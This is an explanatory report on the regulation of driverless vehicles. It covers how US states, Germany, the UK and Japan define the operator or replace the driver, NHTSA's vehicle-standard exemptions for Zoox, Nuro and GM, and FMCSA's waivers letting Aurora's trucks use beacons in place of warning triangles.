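Several states settled by statute who counts as the operator. Florida's law, as amended in 2019, makes the automated driving system the operator whenever it is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the vehicle. In 2017, Texas made the system's owner the operator for the purpose of judging compliance with traffic law, and treated the system itself as licensed. Georgia's definition of an operator includes a person who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move with the system engaged. Under California's 2012 law, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever engaged the technology.

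These choices lead to different answers when something goes wrong. Florida's wording clearly gives the car an operator, but that operator is software, which can't give its name to a police officer. Texas's wording points to a company. Under Georgia's definition, a lawyer could at least argue that a passenger who presses "start ride" on a touchscreen is the operator, although the company that dispatched the taxi seems a much better candidate.

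Florida also had to deal with the driver's duties one at a time, because making the system the operator would not have been enough. After a crash, a human driver must stay, give information and help anyone who is hurt, but the system can't get out and help. The state lifts these requirements for a fully autonomous vehicle if the owner or someone acting for them promptly reports the crash to the police, or if the vehicle can alert the police itself.

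### New York's hand on the wheel

According to Stanford CIS's *Are Autonomous Cars Even Legal?*, Smith read the state codes in 2012 and found only one clear problem. New York forbids anyone to operate a motor vehicle without "at least one hand … on the steering mechanism at all times" while it is moving.

A company could argue that even this rule doesn't cover a car that no person is operating, because the rule begins "no person shall operate". New York's legislature seems not to have read it that way. In 2017 it allowed tests of automated vehicles "notwithstanding" the hand rule, with a licensed person in the vehicle, and it has since renewed the permission. Lawmakers would hardly have needed to set the rule aside for cars that it didn't cover.

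Attempts to go further have failed so far, including the governor's 2026 bill, which was shelved. The hand rule therefore remains in the code, with an exception for supervised testing. Repealing the rule alone would not allow driverless taxis, because the testing law separately requires a licensed person.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany, the UK and Japan have each written a statute that replaces the driver's legal role instead of reinterpreting the word "driver". Germany's came first, in July 2021. It allows a vehicle to drive itself with no driver on board inside a defined operating area. The federal vehicle authority, the KBA, must issue an operating permit for the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law must approve the area.

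The law then divides up the driver's job. The vehicle must be able to obey the traffic rules for drivers by itself. The manufacturer must show that the electronics and radio links are secure. The keeper, usually the company running the service, is responsible for maintenance and for ensuring that somebody carries out the duties of the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor.

The supervisor is a human, normally in a control room, who can switch the driving function off and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't steer and needn't watch each vehicle continuously. If a fallen tree blocks a driverless bus and the only way past is across a solid white line, the bus has to stop, propose crossing it and send the supervisor enough data to judge the manoeuvre. If the supervisor approves, the bus drives round the tree by itself.

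If the bus hits a cyclist, for example, the bus itself must stop and enter a minimal risk condition, because a driver would have had a duty to stop. The supervisor must then contact the passengers immediately and take whatever measures road safety requires, which presumably include calling an ambulance. The keeper must have arranged for a supervisor to be available, and must store data about the crash.

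It is less clear who gives the cyclist a name and address. It is probably the keeper, who has to arrange compliance with traffic rules that aren't directed at the driver. The keeper can also be traced through the number plate, so in practice the cyclist should be able to find somebody.

Germany passed this law when the Vienna Convention still required every vehicle to have a driver, without exception. Keeping a named human who could always switch the vehicle off made the law easier to defend under the treaty. It also added a cost, because supervisors in Germany must have technical qualifications as well as training. The law does not fix the number of vehicles per supervisor, so the cost per vehicle should fall if one person can safely supervise many.

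### The UK's authorised companies and immune users

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, places more responsibility on companies. Each vehicle authorised as self-driving must have an "authorised self-driving entity", generally the manufacturer or software developer. This entity answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives, and must be of good repute and in good financial standing. The Act also requires ministers to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a stricter benchmark than the average driver used in the crash studies of Waymo.

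Some authorised cars will have a person in a position to take the controls, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, this person is immune from offences arising from the way the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light while the user is reading, for example, the user has committed no offence. But the car can issue a "transition demand" for the user to take over, and a user who hasn't done so when the allotted time runs out becomes answerable for the driving again.

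The user-in-charge also keeps the driver's duties that don't involve controlling the vehicle, such as insurance and seat belts for children. This splits the driver's duty after a crash. The Road Traffic Act 1988 requires a driver to stop, to give a name and address to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking, and in some cases to report to the police. Stopping is part of how the vehicle drives, so if the car doesn't stop, the authorised entity answers to the regulator. The user-in-charge, who is there to do so, must still give the name and address and make any required report.

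A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge. For such journeys, the Act requires a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the way. A crash is plainly such a problem, so the operator should have to get help and inform the police. The Act leaves the details to regulations and lets ministers adapt older traffic laws that still refer to a driver. The UK has designed this replacement for the driver more thoroughly than it has tested it, since ministers have aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

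### Japan's permit for operation without a driver

Japan's amended Road Traffic Act, in force since April 2023, created a category called "specified automated operation" for Level 4 vehicles and excluded it from the legal meaning of driving. A vehicle in this category therefore has no driver in law.

In Japan, an operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The application has to include a plan for the service, and the commission consults the transport minister and the mayors of the places concerned. One test is whether the service would improve convenience or welfare for local people, whereas a German or British authority asks mainly about safety.

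In Japan, the permit holder must appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it from elsewhere. Japan's law is the most explicit of the three about crashes. A supervisor on board has to help the injured, make the road safe and tell the police. A remote supervisor can't help the injured in person, so they must instead call the fire service, which runs Japan's ambulances, report to the police and send a member of staff to deal with any danger on the road. The operator therefore needs staff near enough to reach the vehicle, which is easy for a bus on a fixed route but expensive for taxis spread over a region.

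Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention doesn't apply to Japan, which belongs only to the Geneva Convention. Japan's law therefore has to rely on one of the looser readings of the old driver clause, as American practice does. No other government seems to have stopped Japan from doing this.

### When a person in a control room becomes a driver

All these laws depend on the distinction between helping a vehicle and driving it. Germany clearly distinguishes a technical supervisor who approves a manoeuvre, who isn't the driver, from a person who steers from a distance, who is the driver under a separate regulation on remote driving in force since December 2025. In Texas, the 2017 law made the system's owner the operator while the system was engaged, so a remote assistant who gave advice would not have become the operator.

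Under the British Act, a vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously if somebody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A company that had staff watch every taxi on a screen, ready to brake, might run a safer service in its first months, but in law the taxis would not be driving themselves. The company would need another legal basis for the service, with the remote person as the driver.

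Remote assistance can also come close to driving, even if the assistant never steers. The definition of dynamic control that Article 34bis relies on includes planning manoeuvres. If an assistant draws a path round some roadworks and the vehicle follows it exactly, the human has arguably done part of the planning. The human is more clearly an assistant if the vehicle checks the path against what its sensors detect and can refuse it. A company that wants its remote staff to remain assistants in law therefore has a reason to build its software that way.

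## Why does a car without a steering wheel need special permission?

In the United States, a car without a steering wheel or pedals needs special permission because several federal vehicle standards require equipment that only a driver would use. Manufacturers may not sell a new vehicle that fails any applicable standard. Driverless taxis that keep ordinary controls don't have this problem, and Waymo has built the country's largest service using such cars. The standards have therefore restricted the design of driverless vehicles much more than they have restricted driverless taxi services.

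### How a driverless car with pedals complies

Each of the dozens of FMVSS covers one subject, such as brakes, lamps or windows, and usually includes a test. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA checks compliance only after certification, when it can buy a vehicle, test it and order a recall if it fails.

These tests cover a car's equipment, not how well its software drives. A car built with a brake pedal that stops it within the required distance meets the brake standard, even if no one ever uses the pedal. Most robotaxi companies add their own technology to a conventional car, as Axios' *U.S. paves road for vehicles with no steering wheel* explains, so they start with a vehicle that already complies.

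Zoox instead designed its vehicle from scratch, with two rows of seats facing each other and no place for a driver. The ban covers introducing a vehicle into interstate commerce as well as selling one, according to NHTSA's notice in the Federal Register (2026), so it applies to Zoox even though the company owns and runs its whole fleet.

### Where the standards expect a driver

Standard 102, on gear selection, requires a display of the selected gear that the driver can see, which is pointless if nobody is driving. The rest of the standard, including the rule against the engine starting in gear, still makes sense for any car.

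Standards 103 and 104 require cars to have windscreen defrosters, plus wipers and washers that clear set areas of the glass. Those areas depend on where a driver's eyes would be. A driverless car detects the road through cameras and other sensors, many of them outside the cabin. Passengers might still like to see out, but their view doesn't affect the driving. No federal standard requires a car to clean its sensors, even though dirt on them does affect the driving.

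Standard 111 requires mirrors and a reversing camera. To test the camera, a technician places cylinders behind the car and checks that they appear on the driver's screen. A driverless car could detect every cylinder and still fail because it has no screen. NHTSA plans to require such cars to detect the cylinders instead of displaying them, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). NHTSA will then need a reliable way to tell from outside the car what the software has detected.

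Standard 126 covers electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. In the main test, a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way and then the other at about 50 mph, and instruments record whether the car keeps rotating after the wheel returns to the centre. In a car with no steering wheel, the machine has nothing to turn. Engineers could send an equivalent command straight to the steering motor, but the standard defines each turn by steering wheel angle, so somebody has to decide which command is equivalent.

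Standard 135 is the clearest obstacle. It requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", as Sidley quotes it. It also limits how hard the tester may press the pedal when measuring stopping distance. A driverless car with no brake pedal would therefore not comply, even if it stopped in half the permitted distance.

Some of these rules will be easier to fix than others. NHTSA can deal with the gear display, wipers and defroster in a sentence or two by excusing vehicles without manual controls. But it has to write new tests for rear visibility and stability control rather than delete those standards, because a driverless car also needs to avoid reversing over a child and to recover from a skid.

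### The law requires a brake pedal but not a steering wheel

Press reports and NHTSA appear to disagree about whether the law requires driver controls. In March 2026, Axios reported that fully automated robotaxis don't need them "but the law still requires them". In July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the standards do not require steering wheels and contain only "some indirect references" to them, according to TTNews' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026).

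Morrison is right about the steering wheel, and NHTSA told Google the same thing in 2016. Axios is right if "driver controls" means the brake pedal, which standard 135 explicitly requires. The cars that headlines describe as "without a steering wheel" also lack a brake pedal, mirrors and several other parts, and they break the rules because those other parts are missing.

A standard that refers to manual controls only indirectly can still be an obstacle, depending on how a company's lawyers read it. When General Motors sought permission for a car without manual controls in 2018, it asked for an exemption from the stability control standard. Zoox did not ask for that exemption in 2025, although its vehicle has no steering wheel either.

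### What an exemption requires

A company that can't comply may apply for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations. NHTSA must find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the vehicle safety law. The company must also establish at least one of four grounds. A manufacturer of no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can argue that compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship. Any manufacturer can argue that an exemption would help it develop or test a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle. It can also argue, as Zoox did, that the standards prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies.

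This last ground lets a company offset a missing feature with a better one elsewhere in the vehicle. But it compares one vehicle with another, which is little evidence of whether the software drives as well as a person. Morrison made this distinction when NHTSA approved Zoox, saying that Zoox's systems performed better than those of a compliant vehicle but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate properly, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

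A hardship exemption can last three years. The others can last two years and cover up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, though a company can apply for renewal. At that rate, a fleet the size of Waymo's, about 4,500 vehicles, would take nearly two years to build. The time limit may discourage investors more than the vehicle limit does, because a car factory takes much longer than two years to pay for itself.

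### GM's two petitions and Nuro's one

GM filed its first petition in January 2018, for a version of the Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel or pedals. The company asked to be exempted from parts of 16 standards. NHTSA took 14 months to ask the public for comments, and GM withdrew the petition in late 2020, before the agency had made a decision.

Nuro, a maker of small delivery vehicles, did better. In October 2018 it applied for an exemption for the R2, an electric pod with a top speed of 25 mph and no room for people. NHTSA granted it about 15 months later, in February 2020. Nuro needed relief from only three requirements, for mirrors, a windscreen and a reversing camera. It also applied on the low-emission ground, so it had to show only that the exemption would not unreasonably lower safety. The R2's low speed and lack of occupants made the decision fairly easy. The exemption covered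 up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. Nuro fell far short of that number and later turned to licensing its software to other companies.

GM applied for an exemption again in February 2022, for the Cruise Origin, a boxy shuttle with facing seats. InsideEVs notes that it never received that exemption either. In July 2024, still without a decision, GM stopped work on the Origin and said Cruise would use the next Chevrolet Bolt instead. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, cited the regulatory uncertainty over the Origin's design and the Bolt's much lower cost per vehicle.

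The missing exemption plausibly contributed to the Origin's cancellation, but it is much harder to blame for the end of Cruise. The replacement car would have had ordinary controls and needed no exemption, yet GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work five months later. Cruise had never recovered from its 2023 crash in San Francisco.

### How Zoox got permission

Zoox didn't apply for an exemption at first. In July 2022 it announced that it had certified its vehicle as meeting every federal standard. NHTSA investigated, and in December 2024 an inspection report listed several ways the vehicle appeared not to comply, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025).

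In August 2025, NHTSA closed the investigation and exempted Zoox's existing vehicles for demonstration purposes, on condition that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied. This type of exemption let Zoox carry passengers but not charge them, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains. To collect fares, Zoox also needed a Part 555 exemption.

Zoox filed that application on 22 August 2025, according to the Federal Register. Some sources date it to September, probably because NHTSA published its notice, *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025), on 25 September.

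NHTSA announced its approval on 30 July 2026, 342 days after Zoox filed. It spent 201 of those days reviewing the application and questioning Zoox before it asked the public to comment on the merits. The comment period took 30 days and the decision another 111. Nuro waited longer, about 15 months, even though Zoox's case was harder because its vehicle carries people and can reach 75 mph.

The petition received more than a hundred comments. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and groups representing disabled people supported it, while trade unions and some individuals criticised it, according to Covington.

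Zoox's exemption covers parts of eight standards: 103 and 104 on the windscreen, 108 on lamps, 111 on rear visibility, 135 on brakes, 201 on impacts inside the cabin, 205 on glass and 208 on protecting occupants in a crash. It runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, according to NHTSA's official notice. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) puts the limit at 2,500 vehicles over the two years, but NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* puts it at 2,500 a year, which would let Zoox deploy up to 5,000.

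NHTSA attached many conditions. Zoox must have trained, U.S.-based remote assistants available at all times. It may not sell the vehicles to the public, and it must publish maps of where they operate. The vehicles may not carry children under eight without an adult or run in adverse weather, which makes the missing wipers easier to accept. Zoox must report events such as lane departures and traffic citations every month. It must also tell NHTSA about major software releases and be able to stop the entire fleet if the agency orders it, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026).

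Most of these conditions concern how the vehicle drives, which the exempted standards never covered. NHTSA could, in effect, impose a driving standard on Zoox's software because Zoox's cars have no brake pedal and so needed an exemption. It has no such standard to apply to Waymo's much larger fleet, which complies without an exemption. NHTSA can loosen Zoox's conditions later by issuing new "operational authorizations" as the technology improves.

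An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this arrangement favours whichever company gets an exemption first. NHTSA has said its oversight will evolve with Zoox's technology, and it intends to use the reported data to help write national standards. Those standards could suit Zoox's vehicle better than a competitor's. The risk seems real, though it should shrink as other companies get exemptions and report their own data. The agency is already reviewing an application from Robomart for a slow vehicle with nobody on board.

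The standards prevented Zoox from charging fares, though it has carried passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. It still needed state and local approval after the federal grant. The limit of 2,500 was not yet a constraint, because Zoox had only 105 vehicles when it recalled its fleet in July 2026. It could become one, as Amazon eventually hopes to build as many as 10,000 a year. The small fleet is weak evidence that Zoox wasn't ready to grow, because a company has little reason to build thousands of taxis that can't legally charge fares.

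### Tesla's decision not to ask

Tesla's Cybercab also lacks a steering wheel and pedals. Tesla certified up to 1,000 of them without seeking an exemption, and NHTSA was investigating by early September 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Tesla says the federal rules on manual controls don't apply to the car, according to DaSilva (2026) in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*.

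NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of Tesla's answer contains no information. Outsiders therefore can't tell how Tesla reconciles the Cybercab with the foot-brake requirement. In a 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA said that only a change to the standard could solve that problem.

Self-certification may still work out for Tesla commercially. Zoox went 29 months between certifying its vehicle and receiving the inspection report that disputed the certification. If the Cybercab investigation takes as long, NHTSA may have rewritten the brake standard before the investigation ends. Tesla risks a recall or a fine in the meantime. Zoox avoided that risk by applying for permission, but it had to wait almost a year and then accept the conditions.

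### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA began with the standards that protect people in a crash. In January 2021 it signed a rule that would have excused vehicles carrying only goods from some of these standards and given designers of passenger vehicles more freedom to leave out the controls. White and Shepardson report in *Outgoing Administration Moves to Lift Safety Restrictions for Some Autonomous Vehicles* that the agency estimated savings of about $995 per vehicle. If a taxi lasts 200,000 miles, that is about half a cent a mile, a worthwhile saving but one that would rarely decide whether a taxi service can make money. Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety argued that the agency should instead set minimum standards for the driving systems.

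The final version, issued in 2022, amended 13 standards, contained more than 15,000 words of new text and defined "manually operated driving controls", a term that later proposals rely on. These changes are probably one reason Zoox needed exemptions from only half as many standards as GM had in 2018.

The 2022 rule left alone the standards meant to prevent crashes, where most of the remaining references to a driver are. Between March and June 2026 NHTSA published four proposals to change five of these standards:

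- On 16 March it proposed excusing vehicles without manual controls from the gear display in standard 102.
- The same day, in a separate proposal, it did the same for all of standards 103 and 104, on the windscreen.
- On 1 April it proposed changing standard 110, which requires a label about the tyres on the "driver's side". The label would go on the left side or in another place that NHTSA approves.
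- On 26 June it proposed removing the foot brake from standard 135 for vehicles that no human can drive, while keeping the same stopping distances.

None of the four was final in early December 2026. NHTSA has announced that it intends to change six more standards. It says exemptions for individual vehicles may no longer be necessary if it completes all this work.

| Standard | What assumes a driver | Zoox exempt from part of it? | Rewrite, as of July 2026 |
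|---|---|---|---|
| 101, controls and displays | Hand-operated controls | No | Planned |
| 102, gear selection | Display the driver can see | No | Proposed |
| 103 and 104, windscreen | Clear view for the driver | Yes | Proposed |
| 108, lamps | Switches that a person operates | Yes | Planned |
| 110, tyre label | "Driver's side" | No | Proposed |
| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a screen | Yes | Planned |
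| 126, stability control | Test using a steering wheel | No | Planned |
| 135, brakes | Foot control | Yes | Proposed |
| 201 and 208, occupant protection | Sun visors and their labels | Yes | Planned |
| 205, glass | Glass that a driver looks through | Yes | Not announced |

NHTSA's claim about exemptions may be a little optimistic. Its July list covers seven of the eight standards in the Zoox exemption but leaves out standard 205, which covers glass. Unless the agency adds that standard or Zoox changes its glass, Zoox could still need an exemption after the agency finishes the rewrites it has announced.

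The timing is also uncertain. On 3 June 2026 NHTSA finalised 14 rules that only removed obsolete text, about a year after proposing them. At that pace, the March proposals would become final in spring 2027, and the standards that need new tests would take longer.

New rules can also reintroduce the assumption of a human driver. In 2025 NHTSA required seat belt warnings that partly depend on the vehicle having a driver's seat. According to Covington, manufacturers asked NHTSA to adapt the visual warnings for vehicles without one, but it refused in April 2026, saying that the request was outside the scope of its review and that the subject needed more study.

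On 26 June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a different proposal, AV STEP, which it had made in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Under this voluntary programme, companies would have given the agency more information about their driverless vehicles and could have sought exemptions. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, while safety advocates thought a voluntary programme too weak.

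Removing the pedal requirement will not show whether a car drives well. Morrison wants to finish the first federal standards for driving competence before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Sidley doubts he will, because NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule. The agency is also funding a three-year project to gather data for the standards. The project began in July 2026, so it would end after the term.

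### The bills in Congress

Two bills in the House of Representatives would deal with the problem faster. The SELF DRIVE Act would stop NHTSA from requiring "manually operated controls and equipment intended only to support a human driver" in vehicles that only an automated system can drive. That single sentence would accomplish much of what the agency is now doing one standard at a time, but NHTSA would still have to write the new tests for rear visibility and stability control.

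The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would keep the exemption system but raise the annual limit from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000 and give NHTSA one year to decide each petition. The decision on Zoox's petition, which took 342 days, would have narrowly met that deadline, while the decision on Nuro's would have missed it by about three months. GM would have received a decision, though not necessarily approval, on both of its petitions.

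Neither bill is law. Supporters hoped to attach them to a large highway funding bill, but by August 2026 the effort appeared to have stalled, according to Baker Donelson. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners were still petitioning Democrats in mid-November to abandon the highway bill. Both vehicle bills will lapse when the current session of Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first, and their sponsors will then have to start again.

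### Type approval and the UN vote

A 2022 European Union regulation created an approval procedure specifically for driverless systems, so manufacturers don't have to justify a missing pedal. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods in a set area or along a set route, as well as automated valet parking. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety evidence and tests how the system drives, which no American standard requires.

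European law has been more permissive than American law toward unusual vehicles but stricter on large fleets. The EU limits each type of automated vehicle to 1,500 a year, even if the car has a steering wheel and pedals. The American limit of 2,500 applies only to vehicles that need an exemption. Waymo could expand to about 4,500 cars in the United States without asking NHTSA's permission for any of them. In the EU, registering that many cars of one type would have taken three years.

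The UN forum that adopted the global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026 also amended about 90 other vehicle regulations so they could apply to driverless vehicles. In one vote, it did for countries that use UN rules roughly what NHTSA is doing through a series of separate proposals. The United States voted in favour, as did China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the UK, according to Covington.

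The vote didn't change American law. The forum adopted the rules in two forms, one for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's certificates, and one for countries such as the United States that don't. A country that votes for the second form agrees to put it through its own rule-making process, but doesn't have to adopt it. NHTSA would have to propose a rule, take comments and finalise it, and it hasn't said when it will start. Until it finalises a rule, a shuttle without a brake pedal would still fail the American brake standard, even if it were approved under the UN rules.

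Elsewhere, a UN approval covers only the vehicle itself, so national law still decides whether it may operate without a driver.

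## What happens when a rule requires someone to get out of the truck?

When a rule requires someone to get out of the truck, a company can keep a person close enough to do the task or persuade the regulator to accept a substitute. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, has done both. American rules require the driver of a broken-down truck to get out and place warning triangles along the road. Better driving software would not let a truck do this, so the triangle rule is a good test of how much delay an old rule can cause by itself.

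### What the driver has to put on the road

The main regulation, 49 CFR 392.22(b), covers a truck that stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than ordinary traffic. The driver must turn on the hazard flashers and set out three warning devices within ten minutes. On a two-way road, one device goes about 10 feet behind the truck on the traffic side, one about 100 feet behind and one about 100 feet ahead. On a divided highway, all three go behind the truck, at about 10, 100 and 200 feet. If a bend or the crest of a hill is within 500 feet, the driver must place the device in that direction 100 to 500 feet from the truck, far enough to give ample warning.

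Under Section 393.95(f), the devices must be three reflective triangles or at least six fusees. Fusees are road flares that a driver lights and sets on the road, and they commonly burn for 15 to 30 minutes. Three liquid-burning flares also counted until February 2026, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). Section 393.25(e) requires a truck's exterior lamps to burn steadily, with a few exceptions. A company that wanted to use flashing lights instead of triangles therefore needed relief from all three regulations.

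### Do flashing lights warn drivers as well as triangles?

In March 2023 FMCSA, the federal truck regulator, asked for comments on a request from Aurora and Waymo (Waymo still had a trucking programme then) for a five-year exemption. The Federal Register's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2023) describes their proposal to use amber lights high on the cab, flashing forwards and backwards. The companies argued that a truck with nobody on board could not comply with the existing rule, and that the alternatives to an exemption would cost too much.

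FMCSA may grant an exemption only if the result is likely to be at least as safe as following the rule. Each company offered a study, and FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) describes both.

Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to test 48 drivers on a closed track, half by day and half at night. The drivers came upon a stopped truck on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, and on the shoulder after a curve. After the curve in daylight, 9 of 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck when it had beacons, compared with 12 of 12 when it had triangles. FMCSA called this significantly worse, but with only 24 drivers, all three misses would fall in the beacon group about 11% of the time even if the device made no difference. The researchers concluded that participants preferred the beacons, but 8 out of 10 participants said triangles better signalled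 a stopped truck.

Aurora parked a truck on the right shoulder of Interstate 45 in Texas and used its sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. It tested beacons and triangles for eight minutes each on four road shapes (straight, left curve, right curve and just past a crest), both by day and at night. Overall, 2.75% more motorists responded to the beacons, but triangles did better in five of the eight settings. Neither result is strong evidence, because each device had only about 440 passing vehicles per setting, so chance could shift the response rate by a few percentage points.

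Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so nobody can tell whether motorists were responding to the beacons, the triangles or simply the truck. If triangles have little effect, an equally weak substitute would appear to work just as well.

Where the devices sit is also a reason to expect some difference between them. On a divided highway, the farthest triangle stands 200 feet behind the truck, while the beacons are at the front, usually ahead of a 53-foot trailer. To give drivers the same notice, the beacons have to be visible from about 250 feet farther away, which a car at 70 mph covers in roughly two and a half seconds. But beacons can start flashing as soon as the truck stops, while triangles may not be set out for ten minutes and can blow over.

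### Why FMCSA refused

FMCSA turned the request down on 27 December 2024, nearly 22 months after publishing it. Of the 51 public comments, 25 broadly supported the request, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. Truck makers, freight companies and a national police organisation were in favour. They pointed out that setting out triangles is dangerous because a driver may have to walk beside fast traffic at night or in a storm. Opponents included transport unions, some safety groups and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles. They worried about hills and curves, electrical failure, and trailers that might hide the lights.

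FMCSA agreed that the evidence was too limited to support the exemption the companies had requested, which would have covered every present and future operator of Level 4 trucks nationwide, using "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The evidence came from one test track in Virginia and a short stretch of one Texas interstate, with about an hour of beacon time in Aurora's study. It didn't cover different trailer heights, and neither report described the weather. People also switched on the lights in both studies, so the companies hadn't shown that an automated truck would stop and activate them correctly by itself.

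FMCSA did not accept the danger to truckers on foot as a reason to approve the request, because it covered trucks with no human driver. The agency left open the possibility of a narrower request that better defined the lights and specified the companies and locations.

These were reasonable objections to such a broad request, but FMCSA was comparing beacons with a device whose own benefit nobody had established. On 8 January 2025, twelve days after the refusal, the agency described whether warning devices improve traffic safety as a historically unresolved question.

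### Four waivers and an exemption

Aurora sued, claiming the refusal was blocking progress in autonomous trucking. In October 2025, FMCSA granted the company a waiver, a shorter permission that lasts at most three months. Aurora then said it planned to drop the lawsuit, according to Truck Drivers US. Aurora's *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025) compares the lights to those on emergency and construction vehicles.

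The first waiver ran from 10 October 2025 to 9 January 2026. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) required amber beacons at least 100 inches off the ground, with redundant power sources and a flash rate different from that of the hazard lights. The trucks had to operate mainly on interstate highways. They could not carry passengers or hazardous materials, or pull tanks or multiple trailers. Aurora had to report any crash within five days if the beacons were on or should have been. Other companies could use the waiver if they notified FMCSA and certified that they met its terms. Kodiak, another driverless-truck developer, later did so.

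FMCSA promised to reissue the three-month waiver unless Aurora broke its terms or a safety problem appeared, which made the waiver easier to plan around. FMCSA's January 2026 letter, *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), was a renewal, although some accounts treat it as the start. The agency renewed the waiver again in April and issued the last one for 10 July to 9 October 2026.

When it renewed the waiver in April, FMCSA (2026) explained why it now accepted the same two studies. The waiver named its users, set precise standards for the lights and required reports, which addressed many of the 2024 complaints. The agency also argued that, since nobody knew how much triangles improve safety, it was reasonable to rely on evidence that motorists responded to the lights and the triangles at similar rates.

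The agency's answer on curves is less convincing. It reasoned that interstates have fewer sharp curves and crests, so the settings where beacons had done worse would arise less often. But Aurora had run its study on an interstate, and three of the five settings where beacons did worse were curves or a crest on that road. A stronger argument would have been that the differences in Aurora's study were too small to mean much, but that would also have weakened the study as evidence that the devices are equivalent.

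In April 2026 FMCSA also published Aurora's application for a five-year exemption. Under the first waiver, 34 trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles. According to FMCSA, Aurora reported that the beacons had worked without faults and that no truck had been in a collision while stopped with them flashing. But the beacons had been on for less than ten hours in total, which is long enough to find an unreliable switch but far too short to measure how often motorists hit stopped trucks.

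FMCSA's exemption took effect on 7 October 2026, two days before the last waiver expired. It lasts until 7 October 2031, and other companies can use it if they notify the agency and meet the conditions, according to *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026). The beacons must come on within five minutes, compared with ten under the first waiver. Each truck must stay within its validated operational design domain and still may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Companies must report every year, and within five days of certain crashes.

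*FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that autonomous trucking companies welcomed the decision and that OOIDA questioned its safety. OOIDA had argued that Aurora's evidence did not reflect the full range of weather, light, traffic and road conditions. According to Cruz, the agency replied that the earlier studies and test data, together with the new conditions, would keep the trucks at least as safe. The agency added that drivers would no longer have to step into traffic, a benefit it had set aside in 2024. That benefit matters more now because Aurora asked for an exemption that would also apply when a person is on board. But the reply does little to answer OOIDA's objection about weather, since reporting requirements can reveal a problem only after the trucks are on the road.

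### What the rule cost Aurora

The triangle rule did not stop Aurora from launching. The company started driverless runs in Texas about four months after FMCSA refused the exemption and more than five months before the first waiver. Texas already allowed driverless trucks, but California did not issue its first permits to test autonomous trucks until August 2026, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). Aurora had postponed its launch from late 2024 to April 2025 to finish its own safety validation. It announced that delay before FMCSA's refusal, so an earlier exemption would probably not have brought the launch forward.

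A driverless truck could comply with the rule if somebody put out the triangles within ten minutes of a breakdown. On some early trips, an Aurora observer rode in the back of the cab and could have done this. On a trip with nobody on board, Aurora would have needed staff in a following vehicle or stationed near the route. FMCSA wrote in its April 2026 letter that no commercial truck had previously operated without a driver who could place warning devices. That fits with Aurora having kept someone close by before the waiver. But FMCSA can grant waivers only for "unique" events, so it had a legal reason to describe the situation this way.

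In May 2025, a few weeks after the launch, Aurora moved its observer into the driver's seat. It said PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked for someone there because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora also said the observer would not drive and was not needed for safety. An observer could easily set out warning triangles, but Aurora didn't give that as the reason.

When the first waiver took effect that October, Aurora no longer needed anyone to set out triangles, but it kept the observers. It planned to start running without them in 2026, on trucks from a different manufacturer, International. So a person stayed in the cab because of PACCAR's request, not the triangle rule. The rule's burden on Aurora up to then was mostly legal fees, management time and whatever it spent on having people nearby during its first weeks.

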